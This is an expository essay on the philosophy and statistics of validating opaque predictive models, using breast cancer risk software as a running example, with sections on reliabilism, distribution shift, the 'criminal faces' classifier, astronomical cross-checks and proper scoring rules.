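# Validating predictive models whose internal logic is opaque

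## Opaque models and what it means to validate one

A predictive model is a procedure that takes facts about a case and returns a statement about something nobody has yet observed, such as whether a patient will fall ill or how high the sea will rise along a coast. Some models are short formulas that a person can work through by hand. A model is opaque when its users cannot follow or check the steps from input to prediction, either because the steps are too many and too complicated or because the owner keeps them secret. Validating a model means finding out whether its predictions are accurate enough to rely on for a given use.

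A current example is Allix5, breast cancer screening software that the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, authorised in a letter of 30 May 2025. The Boston firm Clairity sells it as Clairity Breast. It takes a routine screening mammogram of both breasts and returns the probability, as a percentage, that the patient will develop breast cancer or receive a diagnosis of it within five years. A Boston hospital has since given its first patient such a score, according to AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC*. Hall (2026) reported in *Mammography News* that in November 2026 the FDA cleared a similar product, Mammo Risk, which also works with three-dimensional mammograms.

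Suppose the software puts one woman's five-year risk of breast cancer at 4 per cent. According to the company's announcement, published in Applied Radiology as *FDA Clears First AI Tool to Predict 5-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2025), the software finds patterns that may be invisible to the human eye. If they are, her radiologist cannot check the figure by looking at the image. What would justify her or her doctor in acting on it?

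### What makes a model opaque

Most philosophers start from the definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t when at least one epistemically relevant element of the process is unknown to X at t. Opacity on this account is a relation between a process and a person, so the same program can be opaque to a doctor and open to its programmer. Humphreys notes that opacity can also disappear, as it would if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that now need a simulation.

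The definition is hard to apply because people disagree about which elements are "epistemically relevant", meaning that they matter to whether the result is justified. Readers of a mathematical proof may disagree about whether a certain step needs to be spelled out or is too trivial to count. Philosophers have long argued over whether users of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and display to know that the display is accurate. The definition does not settle that argument, which also underlies much of the dispute over opaque models.

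Humphreys adds a stronger notion, on which a process is essentially opaque to X if X, given the kind of being X is, could never know all the relevant elements. He thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and too complex for us to reproduce. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects to the mention of speed, because even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, yet anyone can read the code and the logs afterwards. For Creel, the obstacles are that checking every step of a large program could take longer than a lifetime, and that it is hard to see how the steps combine even after somebody has checked each one.

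A model can be opaque because it is too complex to follow, because a company or state keeps it secret, or because its user lacks the technical training to understand it. Burrell distinguished these sources of opacity in 2016, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) takes up the distinction. Disclosure addresses secrecy and teaching addresses lack of training, but neither helps much with a network whose computations nobody can survey. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the chance that a defendant will reoffend, is a black box because its owner withholds it; its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to follow. A very large program can be complex and still fairly open to engineers who have a good map of its parts.

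Creel goes on to divide transparency by what a person might know about a system:

- **Functional transparency** is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, that is, the high-level rules that turn input into output. Climate models often lack it, because their builders have added local fixes that make the program work for no principled reason.
- **Structural transparency** is knowing how the code carries the algorithm out. Cosmologists who ran the same model in two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, uncovered coding errors that their field had not noticed.
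- **Run transparency** is knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the computers of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the results, and no study of the code would reveal it.

A person can have any one of these without the others. An engineer with access to a neural network's weights (the numbers set by training) could in principle trace every calculation behind the woman's 4 per cent and still not know what rule the network had learned. So a demand that a company "open up" its model is ambiguous. Publishing the code would not reveal, for example, that a reoffending score rests on arrest records that police practice has skewed by race. Creel points out that discovering this requires knowing how the data were collected.

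### What a prediction claims

A testable prediction needs a target, a population, a time span and a stated accuracy. The authorisation text for Allix5, which Innolitics (2025) reproduces, gives the first three. The target is developing or being diagnosed with breast cancer, the population is patients without known breast cancer who have had a screening mammogram, and the time span is five years. For accuracy, Innolitics' *Allix5* (2025) lists an AUROC of 0.70 (uncertainty range 0.69 to 0.72) on 77,511 examinations of 44,112 patients at five sites. The minimum for acceptance was 0.64.

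AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given many pairs of women, one who went on to develop cancer and one who did not, the software would put about three pairs in ten in the wrong order. AUROC measures ranking but not calibration, which is whether about 4 in 100 of the women who receive a figure of 4 per cent develop cancer. For a woman reading her own percentage, calibration matters more than ranking.

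Changing any of the four parts makes a new claim that needs its own evidence. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models* (2026) covers several systems that take mammograms as input. One, an academic model called Mirai, predicts cancer over one to five years. Another predicts a diagnosis within two years, and a third marks suspicious regions in the current image. Good performance on one of these tasks is weak evidence of good performance on the others.

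### Confirmation, and validity for a purpose

The most cited sceptical account of how much a good result can establish predates modern machine learning. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) discussed computer models of groundwater, climate and buried waste, which scientists and agencies had begun to describe as "verified" or "validated". They argued that to verify a model is to establish its truth, which is possible only in a closed system such as a proof in logic, where the meaning of every symbol is fixed. A groundwater model is open because it needs values for the porosity and conductivity of rock, which hydrologists have measured at only some points and usually at a smaller scale than the model works on. The measurements also rest on further assumptions.

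Concluding that a model is true because its output matches field observations commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If the model is right, the water will stand at a certain level, but finding the water at that level doesn't prove that the model is right. A different model might have given the same level, or two errors inside the model might have cancelled out, often without anyone being able to tell. Oreskes and colleagues therefore hold that a match confirms a model, in the sense of making it more probable, and that many varied matches confirm it more, but that no number of them verifies it. A fit to past records also doesn't guarantee a fit to the future, because an input error too small to notice over the span of the records can grow large over a much longer one, and nature itself may change.

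This argument rules out certainty for every general claim about the natural world, as the three authors accept. It also does not depend on opacity. An interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow how each input affects the prediction, is in the same logical position as a neural network when it fits its data. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found modellers divided between those who thought validation essential and those who thought it impossible. Some of that division must come from the word "validation", since some people want proof and others want a serviceable tool.

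In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2020) argues that evaluators should drop the demand for truth and test hypotheses of the form "model M is adequate for purpose P". Most scientific models contain assumptions that their makers know to be false, so testing whether the whole model is true makes little sense. Talk of "confirming the model" can also lead people to trust outputs on which the successful test had no bearing. M is adequate for P in a given type of use if people who rely on M in that way are very likely to achieve P. A type of use includes the user, the method and the circumstances.

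Parker's example is a model of storm surge, the local rise of the sea near a hurricane. Its purpose is to predict whether the water at particular places will pass a hazardous level within 48 hours. The users are forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, who follow a set procedure, with electrical power available and in a climate like today's. If they gave the same program poorer starting data, it might no longer be adequate. One correct forecast does not make a model adequate, because it could still fail in most similar cases.

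Calling a model "valid" is shorthand for "valid for a purpose", which means accurate enough, under stated conditions, for a stated use. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* describes how climate scientists treated some new models whose results implied far more warming than decades of earlier work. They gave those models less weight or left them out when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. Similarly, a mammogram model might be valid for choosing which tenth of patients to call back first but not for telling one patient her percentage risk.

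This standard can be hard to meet. The philosopher Katzav argued in 2014 that nobody can establish whether climate models are adequate for predicting long-term change to within a set margin of error, and that evaluators should ask only whether the results are real possibilities. Parker replies that showing what is possible is also a purpose, and an easier one to test for. That seems right, but a model validated only for that purpose can't provide the probabilities that some users need.

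### Training data, held-out data and distribution shift

The easiest way to test whether a model is adequate is to check it on a fair sample of its intended uses, but evaluators often cannot do this. For example, they test a model of how radioactive material drifts after a reactor breach on other materials in other places, rather than wait for a breach. Parker notes that if those places are flat and the land around the reactor is hilly, success there may give only weak support for using the model near the reactor.

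When a model learns from examples, a training program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs agree with the known outcomes of past cases. Agreement on those cases proves little, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can in effect memorise the answers. Developers therefore set some records aside before training and test the model on these held-out cases. Oreskes and colleagues described an older version of this practice in hydrology and how modellers usually spoiled it. They fitted a model to the first part of a record and compared its results with the second part. When the match was poor, they adjusted the model again, which turned the second part into training data too.

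Held-out cases usually come from the same source as the training cases, but next year's patients and those at other hospitals do not. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was built on and those it is used on. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, gives the example of software that identifies people by the curve of the mouth and will probably fail once they put on face masks. In mammography, the change can be just a new brand of X-ray machine. Mirai was trained on about 210,000 mammograms taken at one Boston hospital on one manufacturer's equipment, and *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* (2026) compares it with three other algorithms on the various machines used in the UK screening programme.

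Mirai's published scores vary a good deal. The review *Deep learning in breast cancer risk prediction* lists an AUROC of 0.79 on a test set of 13,356 cases. In a later comparison by Arasu and colleagues, summarised in *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening*, Mirai reached 0.67 over five years, against 0.61 for Tyrer-Cuzick, a traditional risk model. The studies differed in design as well as in patients, so the gap can't be attributed to distribution shift alone. Still, an accuracy figure describes how a model performed on a particular set of cases, and should always be quoted with those cases identified.

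### Accuracy, representation and benefit

People who ask whether a model "works" may be asking whether its predictions are accurate, whether it represents how the world works, or whether using it does good, and the answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another.

A model can predict accurately without representing much of the process behind the outcome. Creel cites Ray Fair's 1978 model of US elections, in which a strong economy returns the party in power. The correlation is fairly robust, but political scientists do not count it as a satisfying theory until someone explains the process behind it. A mostly faithful model can also predict badly. In one of Parker's examples, a simplification inside a model amplifies ordinary errors in the starting data and makes the predictions wrong. Representation matters most for prediction when conditions change, because people who know only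 that a correlation has held so far cannot easily tell when it will stop.

An accurate five-year score benefits a woman only if she or her doctor does something differently because of it, and the change helps more than it harms. The authorisation text for Allix5 excludes care recommendations and use of the score as the sole basis for a clinical decision. By contrast, *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (2026) used Mirai's one-year scores to choose patients for a faster workflow, with the cut-off set at the top tenth of scores on 114,229 earlier mammograms from the same area. Whether those patients benefited depends on how much sooner the ones with cancer were diagnosed and how much the false alarms harmed the others, neither of which AUROC measures.

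The kinds of evidence about opaque models bear on these questions unequally:

- Philosophical argument, including the reliabilist view that a process yielding mostly true beliefs justifies them, concerns whether accuracy can be enough without representation.
- Scoring theory, including scores that reward a forecaster for stating the true probability, defines accuracy.
- Held-out tests measure accuracy on cases from the same source as the training data.
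- Checks at new hospitals measure accuracy under distribution shift.
- Forecasts recorded in advance measure accuracy when nobody yet knows the outcome.
- Randomised trials measure benefit.
- Case reports of failure bear on accuracy and benefit, one model at a time.
- Studies of distorted targets ask whether accuracy and benefit survive once people act on a measure.
- Inspection of a model's interior bears on representation.

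## Arguments over whether opacity weakens the case for a prediction

A radiologist who cannot understand how software gave a woman a risk score of 4 per cent can still check how often such scores have been right. Philosophers, economists and statisticians disagree about whether a good record is enough to support a prediction. Much of the dispute is about how far past success is evidence about the next case.

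### Judging by predictions alone

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued in "The Methodology of Positive Economics" that theories should be judged by their predictions. Critics had complained that economic theory rests on false assumptions, such as that firms calculate how to maximize profit. Friedman replied that the purpose of a theory is to predict what nobody has yet observed, and that no theory's assumptions are fully realistic. He concluded that the test of a theory is whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose at hand. In one of his examples, an expert billiard player plays as if he had worked out the equations for the path of each ball. The theory that he actually works them out predicts his shots well, although it is false.

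The conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. Nobody can yet check a prediction about something unobserved, so anyone deciding whether to rely on it needs other evidence, which may include how realistic the assumptions are. The philosopher Daniel Hausman compared this to buying a used car. A buyer who cares only about how the car will drive still has reason to look under the bonnet, because a test drive covers few roads and little time. Friedman partly conceded this when he wrote that a theory must come with an account of when it works. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum works well for a heavy ball dropped from a roof but badly for a feather. People who understand air resistance can tell in advance which objects the formula will fail for, which they could not do from a record of dropped balls alone.

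Leo Breiman brought a similar view into statistics with "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001). Most of his colleagues, he wrote, began by assuming a simple random process behind the data and then estimated its parameters. A minority treated the process as unknown and looked for any procedure that predicted well. Breiman sided with the minority. He argued that conclusions drawn from a fitted model describe the model, that they describe nature only if the model resembles it, and that accuracy on fresh data is the best available evidence of resemblance. Complicated procedures often predicted best, so he thought statisticians should accept them despite their opacity. (He took accuracy and interpretability to be in conflict, which Cynthia Rudin has since disputed.)

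Breiman also pointed out that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He used this to criticize statisticians who draw conclusions about nature from a single fitted model. But it is a problem for his own view too, because models that score alike on the available data can disagree about cases unlike those data. In a published comment, the statistician David Cox objected that people often want predictions under conditions quite different from those that produced the data. One of his examples was the future course of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease.

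### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out reliabilism in 1979. On this view, people with good eyesight are justified in believing what they see, because sight is mostly right, even if they know nothing about the retina. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations in 2018 under the name of computational reliabilism, and Durán has since extended it to machine learning. The core argument is short:

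1. A belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs.
2. People can have good evidence that an algorithm tends to produce true outputs without being able to follow its steps.
3. So people can have good evidence that they are justified in believing an opaque algorithm's output.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) gives the fullest account of how reliability justifies belief in an algorithm's output. On this account, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose at hand. Reliability is a propensity to do this over a suitable range of cases, so a good record is only evidence of it.

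The rival view is that people must know something about how a model gets from input to output before they believe the result. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that this demand leads to a regress. Suppose a doctor uses one program to diagnose melanoma from a skin image and another to mark the parts of the image that led to the diagnosis. The doctor now needs a reason to think that the marks reflect how the first program reached its diagnosis, and the second program may be just as hard to follow. The regress arises for add-on explanations like this one, but not for models simple enough to read directly. Durán and Jongsma are also not quite consistent, since they write that reliabilism does not require transparency but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

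They quote a formal version of reliability from the 2018 paper, which compares two probabilities:

P(next results trustworthy | earlier results came from a reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | earlier results came from an unreliable process by luck)

The inequality separates skill from a lucky streak. But it sets no minimum for the left-hand side, and applying it requires already knowing which kind of process produced the earlier results.

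To find that out, people look for what Durán calls reliability indicators. The 2018 list had four: checks of the program against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether its results depend on quirks of the model, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Durán now sorts indicators into three types:

- technical performance, such as accuracy, error rates, the handling of data and tests on data from other sources
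- scientific practice, meaning how far the program builds in accepted concepts, theories and expert judgement
- social assessment, in which other researchers debate the results, try to replicate them, and accept or reject them

Durán argues that good technical performance is necessary but never sufficient to justify believing a system's output. His main example is BenevolentAI, a search system that links diseases, genes and drugs. Early in the pandemic, researchers used it to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for Covid-19. Other doctors warned that the drug might weaken patients' antiviral defences, and after the debate people accepted the output under narrower conditions. Durán then imagines a version of the system that finds the same drug by sifting data, with no medical theory built in. He argues that researchers would be justified in believing that output only after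 they had fitted it into existing knowledge of the disease and run some clinical trials.

The comparison may weaken the account slightly. Randomised trials later found that baricitinib reduced deaths among patients in hospital with Covid-19, and after that it hardly mattered how the system had come to suggest it. Indicators of good scientific practice seem to matter most before anyone has tested the output directly.

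In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) raises three difficulties. The first is how warrant passes from good practices to a particular result. Durán leaves this open, and declines to discuss how an indicator confers reliability or how to weigh conflicting indicators. The second is that facts about a tool's inner workings may be indispensable to its reliability. We trust a mercury thermometer partly because somebody knows that mercury expands steadily with heat. The third is opacity about error. A user who doesn't know how a program goes wrong cannot tell which of its outputs to doubt, even if most are right.

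Even a justified belief in a prediction does not determine how to act on it. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in premature babies. Doctors could accept the same risk estimate and still disagree about treatment. Some would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

### The analogy with drugs

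The philosopher Alex John London defended opaque medical models in 2019 by comparing them with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. Good evidence that a drug works justifies its use without a known mechanism, so good evidence that a model performs well should justify using the model too. London added that medicine's explanations have often been wrong, and that treatments with a convincing rationale have failed when they were finally tested.

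In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski reject an argument by analogy for testing learned models with randomised trials. Drugs and learned models both rest on associations, lack a guiding theory and work in ways nobody can follow. The argument predicts from these shared properties that randomised trials, which show which drugs work, will also show which models work. Thomas Reid used the same kind of analogy in 1785 when he reasoned that planets resembling the Earth might also have life. Ratti and Zuchowski object that drug trials succeed despite our ignorance of how drugs work, not because of it, so similar ignorance about models does not guarantee that trials will succeed for them too.

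They think the analogy does hold for designing tests. Drug developers vary the dose, timing, accompanying treatments and kind of patient until they know under which conditions a drug does more good than harm. The equivalent for a model would be a record of who can use it, on what equipment and with what data, how it performs, which errors its makers chose to tolerate, and what decision it is meant to inform. A hospital could compare that record with its own circumstances before adopting the model.

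If Ratti and Zuchowski are right, the example of aspirin supports opaque models only where researchers have done comparable work, as they have begun to do with a large trial of AI in mammography screening. Evidence about a model may also go out of date much sooner than evidence about aspirin, which weakens the comparison. Every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, and human biochemistry changes slowly, but a model can behave differently after retraining or a change of scanner.

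### Which cases count as the track record

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, but denies that past success alone justifies them. The general record of deep learning is weak evidence because nobody has counted the failed attempts to train a model, and those failures don't make a good model any worse. A particular model's record on held-out data is better evidence, but it carries over to new cases only if they resemble the test cases, and Duede gives two reasons for doubt. First, training often yields many models that score equally well on test data but behave very differently in use. Second, extreme events in many fields are far more common than a bell curve would suggest, and so varied that a test set containing many of them will still miss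 others. Scientists would normally rule out bad models by examining how each one represents its subject, but opacity prevents this.

A test score supports a prediction about future cases only with an extra assumption about those cases. Transparency can support that assumption, but testers can also support it by collecting cases from the place where people will use the model and continuing to check the model there.

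An older difficulty, the generality problem, underlies Duede's argument. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed it against reliabilism in 1998. Every belief comes from a process that belongs to many types, and the types differ in reliability. The process behind the woman's 4 per cent can be classed as a neural network, a network that reads mammograms, one version of one product, or that version applied to women of her age with images from her hospital's machine. The broad classes contain plenty of past cases, but many are unlike hers, and the narrowest class, whose cases would be most like hers, may contain nobody else. Reliabilism counts her belief as justified if the process is reliable, but it has no rule for choosing the class. The choice can matter a good deal in practice, since a model such as Mirai scores quite differently from one study to another.

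Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. The example is IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors. Testers still have to decide where one locality ends and the next begins, which requires knowing what affects the model's errors. If the brand of scanner matters and the day of the week does not, the relevant record is the model's performance on women scanned with the same brand. Opacity makes such knowledge harder to get, though testers can recover some of it by comparing error rates between groups.

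### No free lunch

In this debate, people sometimes cite a set of mathematical results from the 1990s, mostly due to David Wolpert, as proof that no learning method deserves more trust than any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate these results with a person who guesses each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A learning algorithm is any rule that gives a guess for every possible past. There are seven possible pasts (one with no days, two with one day and four with two days), so there are 2⁷ = 128 algorithms.

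Take any one of the 128. Each day its guess is either right or wrong, and every sequence of rights and wrongs corresponds to exactly one history. The algorithm therefore makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. If all eight histories are equally likely, its expected error rate is

(1 × 0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1 × 1) / 8 = 1/2

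The same sum holds for the other 127 algorithms, including counterintuitive ones that predict tasty oatmeal because the last two bowls were bad. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the step that treats all histories as equally likely. If they were, the past would carry no information about the future, so the step amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. The theorems do establish the weaker claim that no algorithm working from data alone succeeds in every possible world. Each algorithm has an inductive bias, a built-in leaning towards some patterns over others, and does well where the world fits that bias. Many standard methods also take a set of candidate models that the user chooses, and learning theory can justify those methods relative to that choice.

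None of this favours either side in the dispute over opacity, because a readable formula has an inductive bias just as a neural network does. But a reader can see more of the formula's bias and compare it with what people know about the subject.

### Conditions nobody has tested

In "Gears vs Behavior" (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues for looking inside. A gears-level model describes the parts of a system and how they affect one another. A behavioural model only summarises how outputs have gone with inputs, so the data support it only for conditions like those that produced them. When part of the system changes, people can change the corresponding part of a gears-level model and work out the consequences, but with a behavioural model they may have to start collecting data again. Anyone who wants predictions outside the tested conditions therefore has reason to want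 a gears-level model. Economists know a version of this argument as the Lucas critique.

The argument works only if the gears are roughly right, because a mistaken account of the mechanism can mislead people more than an honest summary of the data would, as happened with London's failed treatments. Wentworth's distinction is also different from the one between opaque and interpretable models. A score that adds up points for age, blood pressure and past hospital stays is easy to follow but has no gears, while a climate simulation has many gears, yet its builders often cannot say why it works. So replacing a neural network with a readable formula does not by itself make predictions under new conditions safer.

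### Evidence about the link to the world

Some philosophers think the debate has focused too much on the model's internals. Sullivan, in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, argues that understanding is usually limited by "link uncertainty", a shortage of outside evidence connecting the model to what it models. Sullivan compares two neural networks. One distinguishes melanomas from healthy moles in photographs and outperformed dermatologists on new images. The other, by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, estimates from photographs of faces whether people are gay or straight. The two are about equally opaque, yet we learn more from the mole network, so opacity cannot explain the difference. Sullivan's explanation is that doctors already had good evidence that a mole's appearance is a sign of cancer, whereas any link between facial shape and sexual orientation is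 scientifically controversial.

Sullivan writes about explanation and understanding, and a model with a weak link to the phenomenon could still predict accurately. But the link also matters for prediction once conditions change. Even a strong link doesn't guarantee that a given model uses it well. Sullivan notes that the melanoma network is accurate only on white skin because of its training images.

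Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that reliability is not enough for trust. Vandenburgh's reason is that we should trust a model only if we can know that its outputs are correct, and knowledge requires a belief that could not easily have been wrong. Someone who looks at a clock that stopped at 8:14, when the time happens to be 8:14, has a true and reasonable belief but does not know the time. Similarly, a model that detects Covid-19 partly from the space above a patient's shoulders in an X-ray could easily have been wrong, even if it has mostly been right. Reliability can also be easy to achieve. If 2 per cent of patients have a disease, a program that always answers "no" is right 98 per cent of the time.

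The last example is a stronger objection to overall accuracy as a measure than to reliabilism, because checking the sick patients separately would show that the program misses all of them. A defender of Durán's version can also partly answer the X-ray case. If reliability covers what a model would do over a range of cases, a model that fails when patients stand differently is less reliable than its record suggests. The demand for knowledge is also hard to apply to predictions that are probabilities. A woman whose five-year risk of cancer is 4 per cent doesn't know whether she will develop it, but she can still reasonably use the figure if it is well calibrated.

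### Who has to judge, and how reliable is reliable enough

Durán and Formanek ascribe reliability to the computation. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, reply that beliefs also depend on the people who read the output. Their example is a rescue robot from the German research project KIARA, which helps emergency services explore places that may have radiation hazards. The screen might label an object "door, 100%". A novice takes this as certain, but a developer who knows the system's limits may not. The same output can therefore contribute to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another. The robot's radiation map works for solid sources, so a police officer who does not know this could misread it in a contaminated laboratory.

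They also argue that the required rate of true beliefs rises with the moral stakes. A driver who half remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays may count as knowing it if a mistake would cost a small fine, but perhaps not if it would be disastrous. Not all philosophers accept this. One could say that the evidence is equally good in both cases and only the sensible action differs, which seems a simpler description for a model that gives probabilities. In practice, both views lead to stricter tests for more dangerous uses.

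Most users and patients cannot run such tests, so Schmidt and Blatt want certifiers to do it for them. Certifiers would need a "construction model" from the developers that lists the main design choices, the parts and how they interact, the expected problems and the measures taken against them. Certification would therefore require some of the transparency that reliabilists hoped to do without. A patient may reasonably trust a certificate, but it only passes on evidence that the certifier must get from test results.

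### A classifier of "criminal" faces

In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on just over 1,850 identity photographs of Chinese men. About 1,120 showed men without criminal convictions, and the rest showed men who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network reached an AUROC, a measure of ranking, of 0.954. Durán wrongly takes this to mean that it classified 95 per cent of the photographs correctly. Wu and Zhang report that it classified about 90 per cent correctly.

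They then checked whether the result arose only because the network was flexible enough to fit anything. They assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, and its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about chance. This rules out a test procedure that gives high scores even to meaningless labels. But random labels are unrelated to anything in the photographs, including lighting, expression and origin, so accuracy would have collapsed whether the network had found a criminal type of face or only a difference in how the two sets of pictures were produced.

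Critics suspected that the result came from the choice of photographs. Police bodies had supplied or published those of the convicted and wanted men, while Wu and Zhang had gathered the others from the internet, where people tend to post flattering photographs of themselves. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov argued in "Physiognomy's New Clothes" (2017) that the network might be responding to facial expression, and Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West also suggested that it had learned to detect smiles. Wu and Zhang had reported that the groups differed in the curve of the upper lip and in the angle between the nose and the corners of the mouth, both of which change when a person smiles. Their steps to allow for lighting, angle and clothing would not remove a difference in expression. A better test would use photographs of both groups taken by the same office in the same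 way.

Followers of Friedman or Breiman might at first count the network as a success, since it predicted well on photographs left out of its training. But they need not accept it for use on the public, because the tests covered only two collections of pictures. The mix of cases would also differ from the sample, in which about two men in five were convicted or wanted. Suppose that in some city the figure is one in a hundred, and that the network misjudges 10 per cent of each group. Among 1,000 men, it would flag 9 of the 10 who were convicted or wanted and 99 of the 990 who were not, or eleven wrong flags for every correct one.

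Durán instead rejects the classifier because, despite good technical indicators, it had no connection with psychology, social research or law, and because societies construct the category "criminal" in different ways. The rejection is surely correct, but a lack of theory is not enough to dismiss an accurate predictor. If it were, doctors should have dismissed aspirin before anyone knew how it worked. It would be more natural to say that background knowledge made a criminal facial structure an unlikely explanation of the score, which gave people a reason to check where the photographs came from. Inspecting the network might also have led them to check this, and Durán grants in a footnote that explanation methods could in principle show that the network ignored scientifically relevant features.

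### Where independent checks exist

Wu and Zhang had no independent way to confirm what their network had picked up. Astronomers often do, and Doboszewski and Elder argue that opaque methods can then be trustworthy. They reason that what we need from a method is some way to catch its errors, and that other methods can catch them without anyone examining its internal logic. They require that the training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, that researchers keep track of biases their choices introduce, and that researchers test the method in domains they have already explored by other means. In new domains, its results must also agree with those of independent methods.

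A search for asteroids in the Hubble telescope's archive meets the conditions for explored territory. About 11,000 volunteers identified 1,488 asteroid trails in the images, and researchers used these to train an opaque classifier. The classifier then picked out 2,487 more candidates, and the researchers inspected these and confirmed 1,701. Inspection left nearly a third of the candidates unconfirmed, so the combination of classifier and inspection deserves more trust here than the classifier alone.

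A method can fail when its training data are too narrow. In cosmology, for example, a network learned to infer the density of matter in a simulated universe from a single galaxy, to within about 10 per cent. When researchers trained it on galaxies from one family of simulations, it could not do the same for galaxies from another, and its opacity made it hard to find out why.

Black hole imaging is a harder case. The Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio dishes around the world, collects data so sparse that many different images would fit them. The collaboration trusts the bright ring in its pictures because several imaging methods agree on it, but distrusts the bright spots on the ring because they change with the method. PRIMO, a newer technique trained on about 30,000 simulated snapshots of black holes, produced an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 that is about twice as sharp.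 Doboszewski and Elder would not rely on the extra detail. It is finer than the telescopes can resolve, so it comes from the simulations, and no other method can check it. Agreement with earlier images would also be weaker evidence than it looks, because PRIMO used a mass estimate based partly on the same observations.

PRIMO's learning method is not especially opaque, but the simulations, which physicists built from theory, are more so. No single simulation of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy satisfies all eleven constraints that observers have set, and the physicists cannot tell whether the fault is in the physics, the numerical methods or the measurements.

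The conditions are easiest to meet where people need the opaque method mainly for speed. Experts could have found the asteroids themselves, for example, given enough time. But no expert can look at a mammogram and confirm that a woman's five-year risk of cancer is 4 per cent. The main independent check is to follow many women given that estimate and count how many develop cancer within five years.

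## How predictions are scored against outcomes

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 women a five-year breast cancer risk of 4 per cent, and 52 of them develop the disease within five years. The expected number was 40. Researchers need a rule for comparing predictions with outcomes, and a way to tell whether chance could explain the 12 extra cases. Statisticians developed much of the mathematics for this while working on weather forecasts and medical safety. It uses only the predictions and the outcomes, so it is the same for an opaque model as for a formula that anyone can read.

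### Scores that favour honest probabilities

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed a score that weather forecasters could not game. Forecasters had by then argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, complained that they often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather.

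In its usual modern form, the Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Evaluators average this score over all the forecasts, and a lower average is better. The average ranges from 0, for a forecaster who is always certain and right, to 1, for one who is always certain and wrong.

Suppose the true chance of rain is p. With probability p it rains and the penalty is (1 − q)². Otherwise the penalty is q². The expected penalty is therefore

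p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only the term (q − p)², which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. So the expected score is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 30 per cent, 0.25 for a forecast of 10 per cent, and 0.30 for a forecast of zero.

A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a worse one. John McCarthy first stated the idea clearly in 1956, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

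Some natural-looking scores are not proper. One is the linear score, which gives a forecaster points equal to the probability they assigned to what happened. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, an honest forecaster expects 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58 points, but one who rules out rain expects 0.70. *Forecasting* (2020) notes that people still use the linear score. The percentage of correct answers is proper but not strictly proper. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, it depends only on which side of one half the probability falls, so a predicted risk of 4 per cent scores the same as one of 40 per cent.

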